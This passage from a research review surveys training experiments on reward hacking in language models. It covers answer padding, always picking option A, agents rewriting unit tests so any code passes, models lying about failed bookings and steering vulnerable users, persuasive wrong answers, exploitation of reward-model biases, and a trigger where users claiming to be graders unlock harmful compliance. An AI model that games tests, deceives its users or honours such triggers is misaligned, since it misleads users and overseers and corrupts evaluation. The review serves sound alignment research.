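Updating the evaluator during training can work better than keeping it fixed. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) used a learned reward that distinguishes expert answers from the policy's own. Mean answer length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the reward stayed fixed, but only from 553 to 648 when the researchers kept refitting it to the policy's latest answers. The policy trained with refitting won 84% of direct comparisons. Padding stops raising the reward once the evaluator has been trained on enough padded answers, so how long a surface heuristic lasts depends partly on whether researchers update the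 evaluator.

With a fixed evaluator, the reward can keep rising after quality starts to fall. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports this for counselling and creative writing, where reward-model scores rose steadily while results on separate benchmarks got worse.

### Penalizing length and getting overconfidence

If a developer responds to the padding by penalizing length, the policy may learn other ways to raise its reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a strong open reward model. It subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

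| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

*Results from Reward Bias Substitution. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its trivia answer is correct.*

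The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also widened the gap between confidence and accuracy on trivia questions, from 0.24 without a penalty to 0.43 with the larger penalty. The paper's explanation is that a policy trained to be brief drops hedges because they use tokens and, as the audits found, reward models tend to penalize them anyway.

However, the gap widened mostly because accuracy fell; stated confidence rose by only 0.04. The hedging account explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the drop in accuracy. Accuracy also varied a lot between seeds, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for the larger penalty, and most of the changes under the smaller penalty were within noise. The penalty did cause the damage, since training without it left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged.

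The penalty might also have pushed the policy towards flattery. In a separate test, eight models responded to posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so flattering such people is one way to shorten a response. But in the training runs, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when a user pushed back did not clearly change. It was already 65% before training, which left limited room for an increase.

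In these runs, suppressing one surface heuristic produced another, overconfidence, which did not require the policy to know anything about who was judging. A developer who sees padding disappear therefore can't conclude that the policy has started to model its evaluator or to answer well. *Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution. The same corrected reward model can produce either result, depending on what the starting policy tends to write.

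### When the right answer is always A

A model can learn a surface rule even when the reward is correct on every training example. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options and always put the correct one first, so a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by always choosing option A. They tested the trained models on new problems with the options shuffled.

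Many of the models increasingly chose option A during training, at different speeds. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose A for 26% of the shuffled problems after ordinary training and for 94% after biased training, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so the outcome depended on the model as well as the reward.

Some models still solved the problems but then gave answers that didn't match their solutions. In one example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly calculated that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, but answered A. A language-model judge found this mismatch in 66% of that model's answers after biased training and in 6% after ordinary training. A stricter check, which looked only for the right number at the end of the reasoning, found it in 19% and 0%.

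The Llama model could already solve most of these problems, so the rule of choosing A displaced an existing ability. One reason may be the order of training. In the first stage, the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Solving a word problem that way is hard, while choosing A always worked, so the models could have picked up the habit before they were allowed to write out their reasoning. The habit would then be due to the training schedule as much as to the rule's simplicity. An experiment that allowed reasoning from the start could separate the two effects.

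The habit also spread beyond mathematics. In a small test on general-knowledge questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A about 77% of the time, compared with 27% after ordinary training. On a single question that offered a violent and an honest way to earn a living, it chose the violent option in 84% of samples when that option came first and in none when it came second.

That swap rules out a preference for violence and shows that the model was choosing by position. It doesn't directly rule out that the model had learned to represent its grader, because a model that represented its grader as accepting only A would make the same choices. A habit is the more natural explanation, since the models kept choosing A on questions unlike those in training and even after correctly reasoning that another option was right. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have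 to change how the model represents the grader and see whether it still chose A.

Mishra and colleagues next trained the biased models for 200 more steps with the options shuffled. Some recovered, but in two of its three runs, the smaller Qwen model still chose A for about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

### What carries over to new questions

When a grader makes a mistake, a policy can learn something about that one answer or about a whole class of answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) distinguished these possibilities in 814 training runs. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected score only if the chance of acceptance was above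 one half.

Each run trained the model on 750 questions and tested it on new ones. Yue and Vance compared how much a grader's error changed behaviour on the new questions with how much it changed behaviour in training. A ratio of 1 would mean the whole effect carried over.

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted an arbitrary fixed set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
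| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| Rejected correct answers because it was strict | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepted wrong answers if they were long | 0.67 |
| Rejected most correct answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

*Results from Yue and Vance, averaged over both models.*

Rewarding a particular wrong answer mostly taught the model to repeat it for that question, whereas rewarding long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. The results differ because the model can tell what kind of question a new one is and how long its own answer is, but not which particular wrong answers the grader would have accepted.

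The same was true of a grader's correct judgements. Models trained with the answer key, or with a much stronger language model as judge, chose which new questions to answer no better than the untrained model did by sampling 32 answers to each question and abstaining where the answers disagreed most. The graders' extra knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred.

On questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, a judge at its default setting accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer only 96% likely to be correct.

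Llama answered twelve training questions about former states correctly, and this judge rejected eleven of the answers. The researchers also tested Llama on 187 capitals of former states that it had previously named correctly and that had not appeared in training. After 120 training steps, it refused to name 98% of them, but it still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

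To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, the researchers copied another strict judge's decisions, changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers, and retrained the models.

| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

*Share of unseen former-state capitals that the models refused to name after training, among those they had named correctly before it. Averages of two runs, from Yue and Vance.*

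The effect didn't require an extremely strict grader. When the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key would, changing the same twelve verdicts raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. The model's overall abstention rate hardly changed, so a developer tracking only that rate would have missed the loss.

These results also suggest that Llama had not learned to predict its judge accurately. At the strictest setting, it refused 62–95% of the questions about former-state capitals on which its judge would have accepted its answer. It also answered most of the questions about present-day states on which the judge would have rejected its answer. One judge rejected 84% of its correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, while the trained model refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. A policy that accurately predicted that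 judge's verdicts would have earned more reward by answering the former-state questions on which the judge would have accepted its answer.

The rewards explain why the model went further than its judge. At this setting, the judges accepted 13–45% of correct answers about former states and 54–92% of those about present-day states. Because "I don't know" earns a reward of 0.5, a policy that can tell only whether a question concerns a former or a present-day state does best by refusing questions about former states and answering the rest. The same arithmetic may account for Llama's jump from 31% to 85%. In training, Llama answered 12 former-state questions correctly and five incorrectly, so rejecting four of the correct answers left about 8 of 17 accepted, or 47%.

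This result is good evidence that the model learned a rule about categories rather than a detailed representation of the grader. But a crude representation of the grader, as something that rejects answers about former states, would have produced the same refusals. Both models were also small, trained briefly and held close to their starting point by a strong KL penalty, so the result doesn't show what longer training would do.

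Using several judges did not help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers.

### Style without a judge

Direct preference optimization can produce surface heuristics even when no one has judged the answers. One cheap way to make preference data is to have a large and a small model answer the same prompts and label the large model's answer as the winner every time. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed why this invites shortcuts. If the large model uses a stylistic feature with probability $p_c$ and the small one with probability $p_r$, a rule that looks only at that feature picks the labelled winner with accuracy

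$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For example, if the large model writes lists in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, the rule "prefer the list" is right 75% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't weaken the rule, because the same two models write every pair of answers.

An overall average can also hide such rules. Suppose the large model uses lists 40 percentage points more often than the small one in mathematics and 40 points less often in coding. With equal numbers of prompts on each topic, lists predict nothing overall, but a rule that also uses the topic is right 70% of the time. A surface heuristic can therefore vary with the prompt without depending on any person.

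The researchers tested two pairs of models on school mathematics problems. A simple classifier that used formatting features such as bold type, but not length, distinguished the winners from the losers with scores of 83% and 100%, where guessing would score 50%.

Policies trained on answers from a single pair of models learned to separate preferred answers from rejected ones much better than policies trained on many models' answers ranked by a language model, but they improved less on other tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the ranked data raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points. Curci and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the single-pair policies exploited style.

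They did not test that explanation directly, because removing every stylistic difference from a large dataset is impractical. Instead, they drew the answers from nine models, again without a judge. This improved the average result for three of the four models they trained, though not to the level of the ranked data. Adding models also changed the content and quality of the answers, so greater variety in style may not fully explain the improvement. The labels still came from a fixed assignment of models to winner and loser, so the trained models had no judge whose beliefs they could represent.

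### Harder loopholes take longer

Experiments so far show that policies learn surface exploits, but most don't compare how quickly different exploits appear. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* by varying how much work a loophole required. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose prompts revealed the answer. The easiest version stated the answer, while the others gave an expression that took one, two or three steps to work out, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12.

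With the direct hint, the model reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each additional step of calculation delayed this, but every version ended close to full reward. The result supports the idea that policies learn simple exploits sooner, but a modest increase in complexity may only postpone an exploit.

The experiment doesn't show that a policy moves from simple exploits to complex ones, because each run contained only one kind of hint. If a prompt had offered both a direct hint and a more complex one, the direct hint would have earned nearly all the reward and left little reason to learn the other. The most complex hint also doesn't require a model of the evaluator. Working out three steps of arithmetic is more complex than copying a number, but a policy can do it without representing who is marking the answer or what they will accept.

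The delay could also be due to how often the model tries each exploit before training, rather than to complexity. An untrained model probably copies a plain answer more often than it works out a disguised one, so training has more chances to reinforce copying. Recent attempts to forecast exploits, such as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), therefore account for how often the starting policy already produces them.

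Wang and colleagues also found that a response can contain good reasoning and still use a surface exploit. In another experiment, a faulty checker accepted any negative number, and some models worked through the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. Language models that read the reasoning for signs of cheating often missed this, although the trick was about as crude as always choosing A.

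### From failed exploits to effective ones

A coding experiment comes closer to showing a sequence within one run. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. They deliberately let the models alter the code that tested their solutions, but never suggested doing so. Both models went through the same three phases of behaviour in all five random seeds.

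During roughly the first ten steps, the models changed the tests in many attempts, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests still contained checks that the model's own solution could not pass. The models then mostly stopped changing the tests and tried to solve the problems. After about step 25, they began changing the tests again, this time so that any solution would pass, and this behavior soon dominated training. By the end, one model exploited the tests in 99.9% of attempts and the other in 78.9%.

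The models seem to have gone back to altering the tests because they earned too little reward from correct solutions. When the problems were easier, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never went back to altering the tests, although the weaker model did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and the lower they set the limit, the sooner the exploit took over.

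GRPO's scoring helps explain this. The models made 16 attempts at each problem. If a successful exploit is the only attempt that passes, its $A$ is about 3.9, but if half of the attempts pass, each passing attempt has an $A$ of 1. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a lucky exploit on a problem that the model can rarely solve. The rare hack in Geodesic's toy model takes over in a similar way.

The sequence doesn't fit a simple progression from surface heuristics to interference with the evaluator. The models changed the tests from the first step, so this behaviour came from earlier training. Those early changes may not have been attempts to cheat, since programmers often write tests alongside their code and these tests contained real checks. The later exploit was more effective but no more complicated. Wu and Tang suggest that the middle phase refined the model's understanding of what would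 pass, but ordinary reinforcement of the few changes that happened to work would also explain the result.

Wu and Tang also examined the models' internal activity. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one idea, such as taking a shortcut or being aware of an evaluation, and averaged the differences in activity to get a direction for each idea. Activity along the shortcut direction rose with the exploit and distinguished exploiting attempts from others with a score of 97, where guessing gives 50. Activity along the evaluation-awareness direction rose moderately in one model and stayed nearly flat in the other. They infer that the models represent the exploit mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking and less as a strategy aimed at an evaluator.

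The sentences they used don't support that distinction. Several of the shortcut examples describe someone working out what an evaluator or metric rewards and supplying only that, which is close to the definition of modeling an evaluator. The evaluation-awareness examples are mostly about being watched or tested. A policy that represents what the tests accept could therefore produce a strong signal for "shortcut" and a weak one for "evaluation awareness".

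A better test would change what the model believes. Researchers could train the finished model on documents stating that the system restores the original tests before scoring, leave the model's access to the tests unchanged, and see whether the model stops altering them.

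## Training experiments in which models tailor answers or deceive

A policy that pads its answers or always picks option A needs no information about who is judging. In another group of experiments, the prompt included information about the evaluator, or the evaluator could not check some of the policy's claims. These policies learned to flatter people, lie to them and single out the most gullible. It is harder to establish whether they internally represented what the evaluator would accept.

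### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the borderline case, because a policy has to read the user's opinion from the prompt but can then just repeat it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested for it by putting the user's guess in the question ("I think the answer is B") and by objecting after the model had answered, and later researchers have kept both tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that such objections lead chat models to drop a correct answer in 10–80% of cases, depending on the model and the wording. Sharma and colleagues also found some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to sycophancy, and many researchers now treat it as the cause. The audits of reward models make this plausible, since several of the models often scored a wrong answer higher when the user had suggested it.

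If preference optimization were the only cause of sycophancy, models trained without it should not be sycophantic. Yao and colleagues tested this with 13 open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some had only been pretrained, others had also been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and others had gone on to DPO or were the finished releases. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and read the probability of each option directly from the model.

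Counting changed answers would not have been enough, because a model can keep its answer either by ignoring the user or by having been very sure to begin with. Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the option that the user suggests. The model's initial lead, and how much of it the suggestion $s$ removes, are

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s)$$

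where $\text{gap}(s)$ is the lead that remains after the suggestion. The answer can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the initial lead. Suppose that a pretrained model gives its answer 80% and the suggested one 10%, a lead of 2.1. A push of 2.5 changes its answer. A finished model that starts at 98% and 1% has a lead of 4.6 and keeps its answer under a push of 3.5, although the suggestion influenced it more.

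By this measure, the two kinds of sycophancy had different origins. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the question. These models gave more weight to a professor than to a source described as unreliable, and they ranked sources in the same order as their later versions. This behavior can't have come from preference optimization, because the models had not yet undergone it.

Models mostly began giving in to objections after pretraining. When a user objected without offering a reason or another answer, the pretrained models largely kept their answers, while every later version dropped them more often, at every level of initial certainty. Two of those later versions had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference optimization. A model can therefore learn to give in by imitating example conversations, and preference optimization is at most one source of this behavior.

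When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up answers they were sure of almost as often as answers they were unsure of. A model that treated the objection as evidence should have kept the answers it was surest of, so Yao and colleagues interpret the behaviour as compliance. A simple rule of conceding when the user objects would explain it. Representing the user as wanting a concession would also explain it, because what the user wants doesn't depend on how sure the model was.

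Some tailoring therefore comes before preference optimization. Training on approval can make this tailoring more common, so a policy doesn't have to learn agreement by trial and error after it has learned to pad its answers.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied the effects of training a model on approval for many rounds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a language model playing the user rated each conversation. Conversations with especially good or bad ratings became thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples for KTO, which learns from labels on single answers. The updated model held the next round of conversations. The experiments used about 128,000 different opening situations in total.

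The researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which approval and good behaviour could come apart.

| Conversation | Why approval is a poor guide | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs | To encourage the plan |
| Booking a ticket | The user can't see that the booking tool returned an error | To report a successful booking, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
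| Advice on a risky action | A user who takes the action enjoys it at first and then rates the model higher | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

*The four environments of Williams and colleagues.*

The starting model behaved well, apart from some of its advice on risky actions and a good deal of political agreement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

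The training method sampled the model's answers at random and reinforced those that got good ratings, without searching for ways to manipulate people. This can still produce manipulation if each small step toward it improves the rating. For example, a reply that warns about drugs a little less firmly may get a slightly better rating, and once such replies are common, training can reinforce a still weaker warning. Williams and colleagues had expected safety training to hinder this more, because the best-rated answers were often ones that safety training was meant to prevent.

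The booking model's lie manipulates the evaluator, but the model could have learned it as a fixed response to an error message. To test this, researchers would have to tell the model that the user had the booking system open and check whether it still lied.

In the first set of experiments, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Susceptible users approved of harmful encouragement, and the others approved of sound advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds, which implied that they were either gullible and dependent on the chatbot or independent. The trained model targeted the susceptible users even when they were only 2% of users.

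If every satisfied user is worth one point, a policy that gives everyone sound advice already averages 0.98, and perfectly targeting dependent users adds only 0.02. Donoway and colleagues' toy model implies that a rule that matters so rarely should take a lot of data to learn. It takes less if the language model can already tell dependent users from independent ones, which it probably learns from pretraining on human writing. In the conversations where the rule applies, following it also raises the rating from zero to one.

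Williams and colleagues report that the exact difference between the two kinds of background doesn't matter, and that the model still targeted susceptible users when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible. This makes the method more worrying in practice, because developers can't prevent targeting by removing hints of gullibility. But it also makes the targeting weaker evidence of evaluator modelling. If any consistent difference between the groups is enough, the model only has to learn which kind of answer goes with which kind of background, and doesn't need to understand its users' weaknesses.

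The trained models' written reasoning is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Training had not involved written reasoning, but afterwards the researchers asked a therapy model to reason before replying to versions of the same user with different character traits. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often included a willingness to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. The model also seemed able to identify the traits that had changed its answer, which suggests some representation of the user. But the model also misread prompts in its reasoning when necessary to reach the rewarded conclusion. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and warn that it may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. A model that had learned a cue-response rule could produce the same justifications afterwards.

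Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Standard safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. In another attempt, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it classified as harmful before each update. The booking model then stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to discourage the user from booking at all, for example by remarking on the weather at the destination. One explanation is that gentle discouragement was among the best-rated behaviour left in the data once the filter had removed the lies. This is simpler than supposing that the policy was working around its overseer. Overconfidence similarly replaced padding in the length-penalty experiment.

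The study involved no real users and measured harmful behaviour, not length or layout, so it doesn't show whether surface heuristics appeared first. It does show that tailoring and deception can appear early when they are highly rewarded and the starting model needs only a few small changes to produce them. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters may be harder to target because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it. It can still learn tricks that work on most raters.

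### Persuading people that wrong answers are right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for such tricks with real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference optimization that uses a reward model. In one task, a policy read a story of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task was trained on human judgements of such arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the policy wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study checked programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 on average.

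Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
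| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*Results before and after training, from Wen and colleagues. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both times.*

People approved of more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase, because judges used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training. When Wen and colleagues trained the policy on actual correctness, it improved at the task, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

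The judges' comments suggest how the wrong answers became more convincing. Before training, the reading policy's answers sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. The programming policy's code became harder to read, and its incorrect programs often passed every test the judges wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests, while the program written before training, which the judge had recognized as incorrect, passed 58.3%.

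Wen and colleagues suggest that the programming policy may have learned to predict the tests people would write. But training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the judges also wrote simple tests, so a policy that had learned only to pass simple tests would have fooled the judges without modeling them. The reading policy also never encountered its human judges. It learned what raised a reward model's score, and the same qualities persuaded people.

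### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this work but ended up questioning it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). Carroll had also co-led the experiments with simulated users. The three accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the study doesn't show that standard training causes models to mislead people.

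When researchers re-ran the reading experiment with the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting policy already answered B in 88.5% of cases. They traced the problem to the code, which cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o compared the shortened stories with the full ones and judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

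In most cases, neither the policy nor its evaluator could identify the right answer, so training could reward almost nothing except a convincing argument.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. To fit the longer text, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also let the policy reason before answering. With the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

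They also tried the new model and prompts with the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but it no longer fell while the reward rose, the pattern they define as reward hacking. This weakens their claim that the missing text alone caused the original reward hacking, since removing the text again did not bring it back. The choice of model or the prompting must have mattered too. Accuracy near chance also doesn't show whether the arguments became more persuasive, which only human judges could have settled.

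Chandna and colleagues re-examined only one of the three training setups. They did not repeat the human study, retrain with the reward model based on judgements of arguments, or retrain the programming policy, partly because each corrected run on the reading task needed eight high-end processors for about three days. They did find that the code for the programming setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why judges found the programs hard to read.

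Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design. They argued that real raters often lack the time to check a long document, and that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and they maintain that they showed unintended deception. Studying evaluators who can't check everything is reasonable, but the paper did not mention that the policy usually lacked the information too. A policy that cannot know the answer has no honest way to earn more reward.

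The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular policies, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary preference optimization than they first appeared. The corrected run suggests that a policy may get more reward for being right than for being persuasive when it can work out the right answer and its evaluator can check it. The programming result has been weakened less, because no one has retrained that policy with the problems fixed.

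### A model taught what reward models like

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic changed what a policy believed about its evaluator, which none of these experiments did. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they made up 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They wrote articles, abstracts and company memos that described these biases as real findings, and continued pretraining Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents.

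They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that actually had those biases. They excluded the other five from this stage by removing example conversations where any of them could have applied. They scored the model on how often it exploited a bias when it had the opportunity.

After learning about the biases from reading, the model still exploited them about as rarely as before. It exploited them more often only when training rewarded doing so, and the increase extended to the five biases that training had never rewarded. One of these was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain why the model started writing such stanzas.

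When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the documents, the model exploited the unrewarded biases much less, so the information in the documents mattered. They also described new biases in news articles within the prompt and asked about an unrelated article. If an article reported that reward models favored blocks of code, the trained model would sometimes put its answer in one. As a control, they attributed similar preferences to mathematicians, academic reviewers and others. Before the reward training, it made almost no difference whose preference the article described. During that training, the model became more likely to follow preferences attributed to reward models, and the gap between these and the controls grew by 11 percentage points.

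Without the control, the poems could have a simpler explanation. All 52 biases appeared in the same set of texts, so rewarding 47 of them might have taught the model to act out everything those texts described, without representing what a reward model accepts. That would not explain why the model treated a new preference differently depending on whose it was.

An open replication provides weaker evidence against the simpler explanation. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B and replaced reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs of high-reward and low-reward answers. Their model also exploited biases it had never been rewarded for. But when they described new biases in the prompt, it followed those attributed to reward models only slightly more than those attributed to other entities, and the margins of error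 largely overlapped.

The training method also mattered. A version that only imitated the high-reward answers learned the rewarded biases but exploited the others less than before. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples in which the model passed up a chance to exploit one of the five, and imitating these would teach it to do the same. DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, so a bias that neither exploits doesn't contribute.

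They also found a feature of the model's internal activity that switched on both when the model exploited several unrelated biases and when it read the documents describing them. This fits a shared mechanism better than separate habits. However, the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and they did not test whether suppressing it stopped the exploitation. The feature would probably look much the same in a model that had learned to act out the documents.

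The original experiment is the best evidence so far that training on a reward can produce a policy that uses an evaluator model. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens without help, because the documents spelled out what the evaluator liked, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn about those preferences during reward training. Example answers also demonstrated exploitation. Marks and colleagues found that the model could learn the behaviour without the examples, but that the examples helped ensure it tried exploitation during reinforcement learning. With 47 preferences that applied in different situations, one general strategy could also replace many separate habits. These conditions are close to those under which *Physics of RL* predicts that reasoning about reward will spread.

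In these conditions, the policy increasingly exploited both rewarded and unrewarded biases during the same training, so the general tendency developed while the specific habits were still being rewarded. A policy can therefore develop a model of its evaluator alongside the habits that model makes possible, at least when it has already learned its evaluator's preferences.

### Users who claim to be graders

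A policy can also learn about its evaluator from the evaluator, or from someone claiming to be the evaluator. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the 20-billion-parameter open model gpt-oss-20b on harmful requests. Some began with a paragraph in which the user introduced himself as John, one of the model's graders, said he gave low scores to hedging, and asked the model to keep the conversation secret. Training rewarded the model for fulfilling a harmful request after this introduction and penalized it for fulfilling the same request without the introduction.

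Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to a separate set of 313 requests, with or without the introduction. After 150 steps, it answered 96% of them harmfully with the introduction and under 1% without it. Midway through training, however, it also gave harmful answers to up to a third of the requests without the introduction. The model seems to have learned to comply more generally at first, and then to comply only with supposed graders.

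This is a rare case of a cruder rule being replaced, within a single run, by one that depends on the evaluator. It resembles Rubruck and colleagues' sorting task, in which people first applied a simple rule to everything and then learned the exceptions. Here too the training data included the exceptions from the start, and the penalty pushed the model to learn them. A chat-trained policy would often face no such pressure. However, there was only one run, and the cruder rule, fulfilling every harmful request, is not a surface heuristic about the form of an answer.

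Khursheed and colleagues then changed the introduction. The model also responded to a paraphrase without the original trigger words, so it had learned more than a fixed phrase. It responded less when the user denied being a grader. A policy that modelled the evaluator accurately should return to its usual refusals after such a denial, whereas one that had learned a loose association with talk of grading would respond less as the introduction became less like such talk. The results don't clearly support either explanation.

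In 94% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning cited the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply. This would be strong evidence that the model had learned to model its evaluator if the reasoning reliably showed what caused the answer, but the main experiment in the same paper is a reason for caution. In that experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers when the request had been rewritten as a mathematics problem, a cue that contains no information about a grader. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps.

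Models that had first learned a written set of rules, including one against causing harm, then received the same training. By step 120, they gave harmful answers almost as often as the original model. In 92% of those answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Similar behaviour therefore came with very different justifications, depending on what earlier training had given the models to explain away. When a prompt mentions a grader's wishes, those wishes are an obvious justification, and the model may cite them whether or not they caused its answer.

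### Cue-response rule or evaluator model

When a model's behaviour changes after new text alters its beliefs about the evaluator, this is good evidence that it models the evaluator only if a control rules out the possibility that other new text would have had the same effect. If a cue-response rule explains everything the researchers observed, it is the better explanation.

| Behaviour | Best classification | Main reason |
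|---|---|---|
| Deferring to a claim in the question (Yao and colleagues) | Cue-response rule | Pretrained models did it before any training on judgements |
| Dropping an answer after an objection (Yao and colleagues) | Undecided | A habit of conceding and a belief that the user wants a concession predict the same answers |
| Encouraging susceptible users (Williams and colleagues) | Cue-response rule | The exact difference between the groups of users did not matter |
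| Lying about a booking (Williams and colleagues) | Undecided | Nobody varied what the model believed the user could see |
| Arguing persuasively for wrong answers (Wen and colleagues) | Undecided | Habits of argument are enough, but no test changed the policy's beliefs about its judges |
| Exploiting unrewarded biases, Claude model (Marks and colleagues) | Evaluator model | New information about reward models had more effect than the same information about others |
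| Exploiting unrewarded biases, Llama model (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Undecided | The advantage for reward models was small and uncertain |
| Complying with supposed graders (Khursheed and colleagues) | Undecided | The response followed the meaning of the introduction, but a denial only weakened it |

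## Frontier models during training and in use

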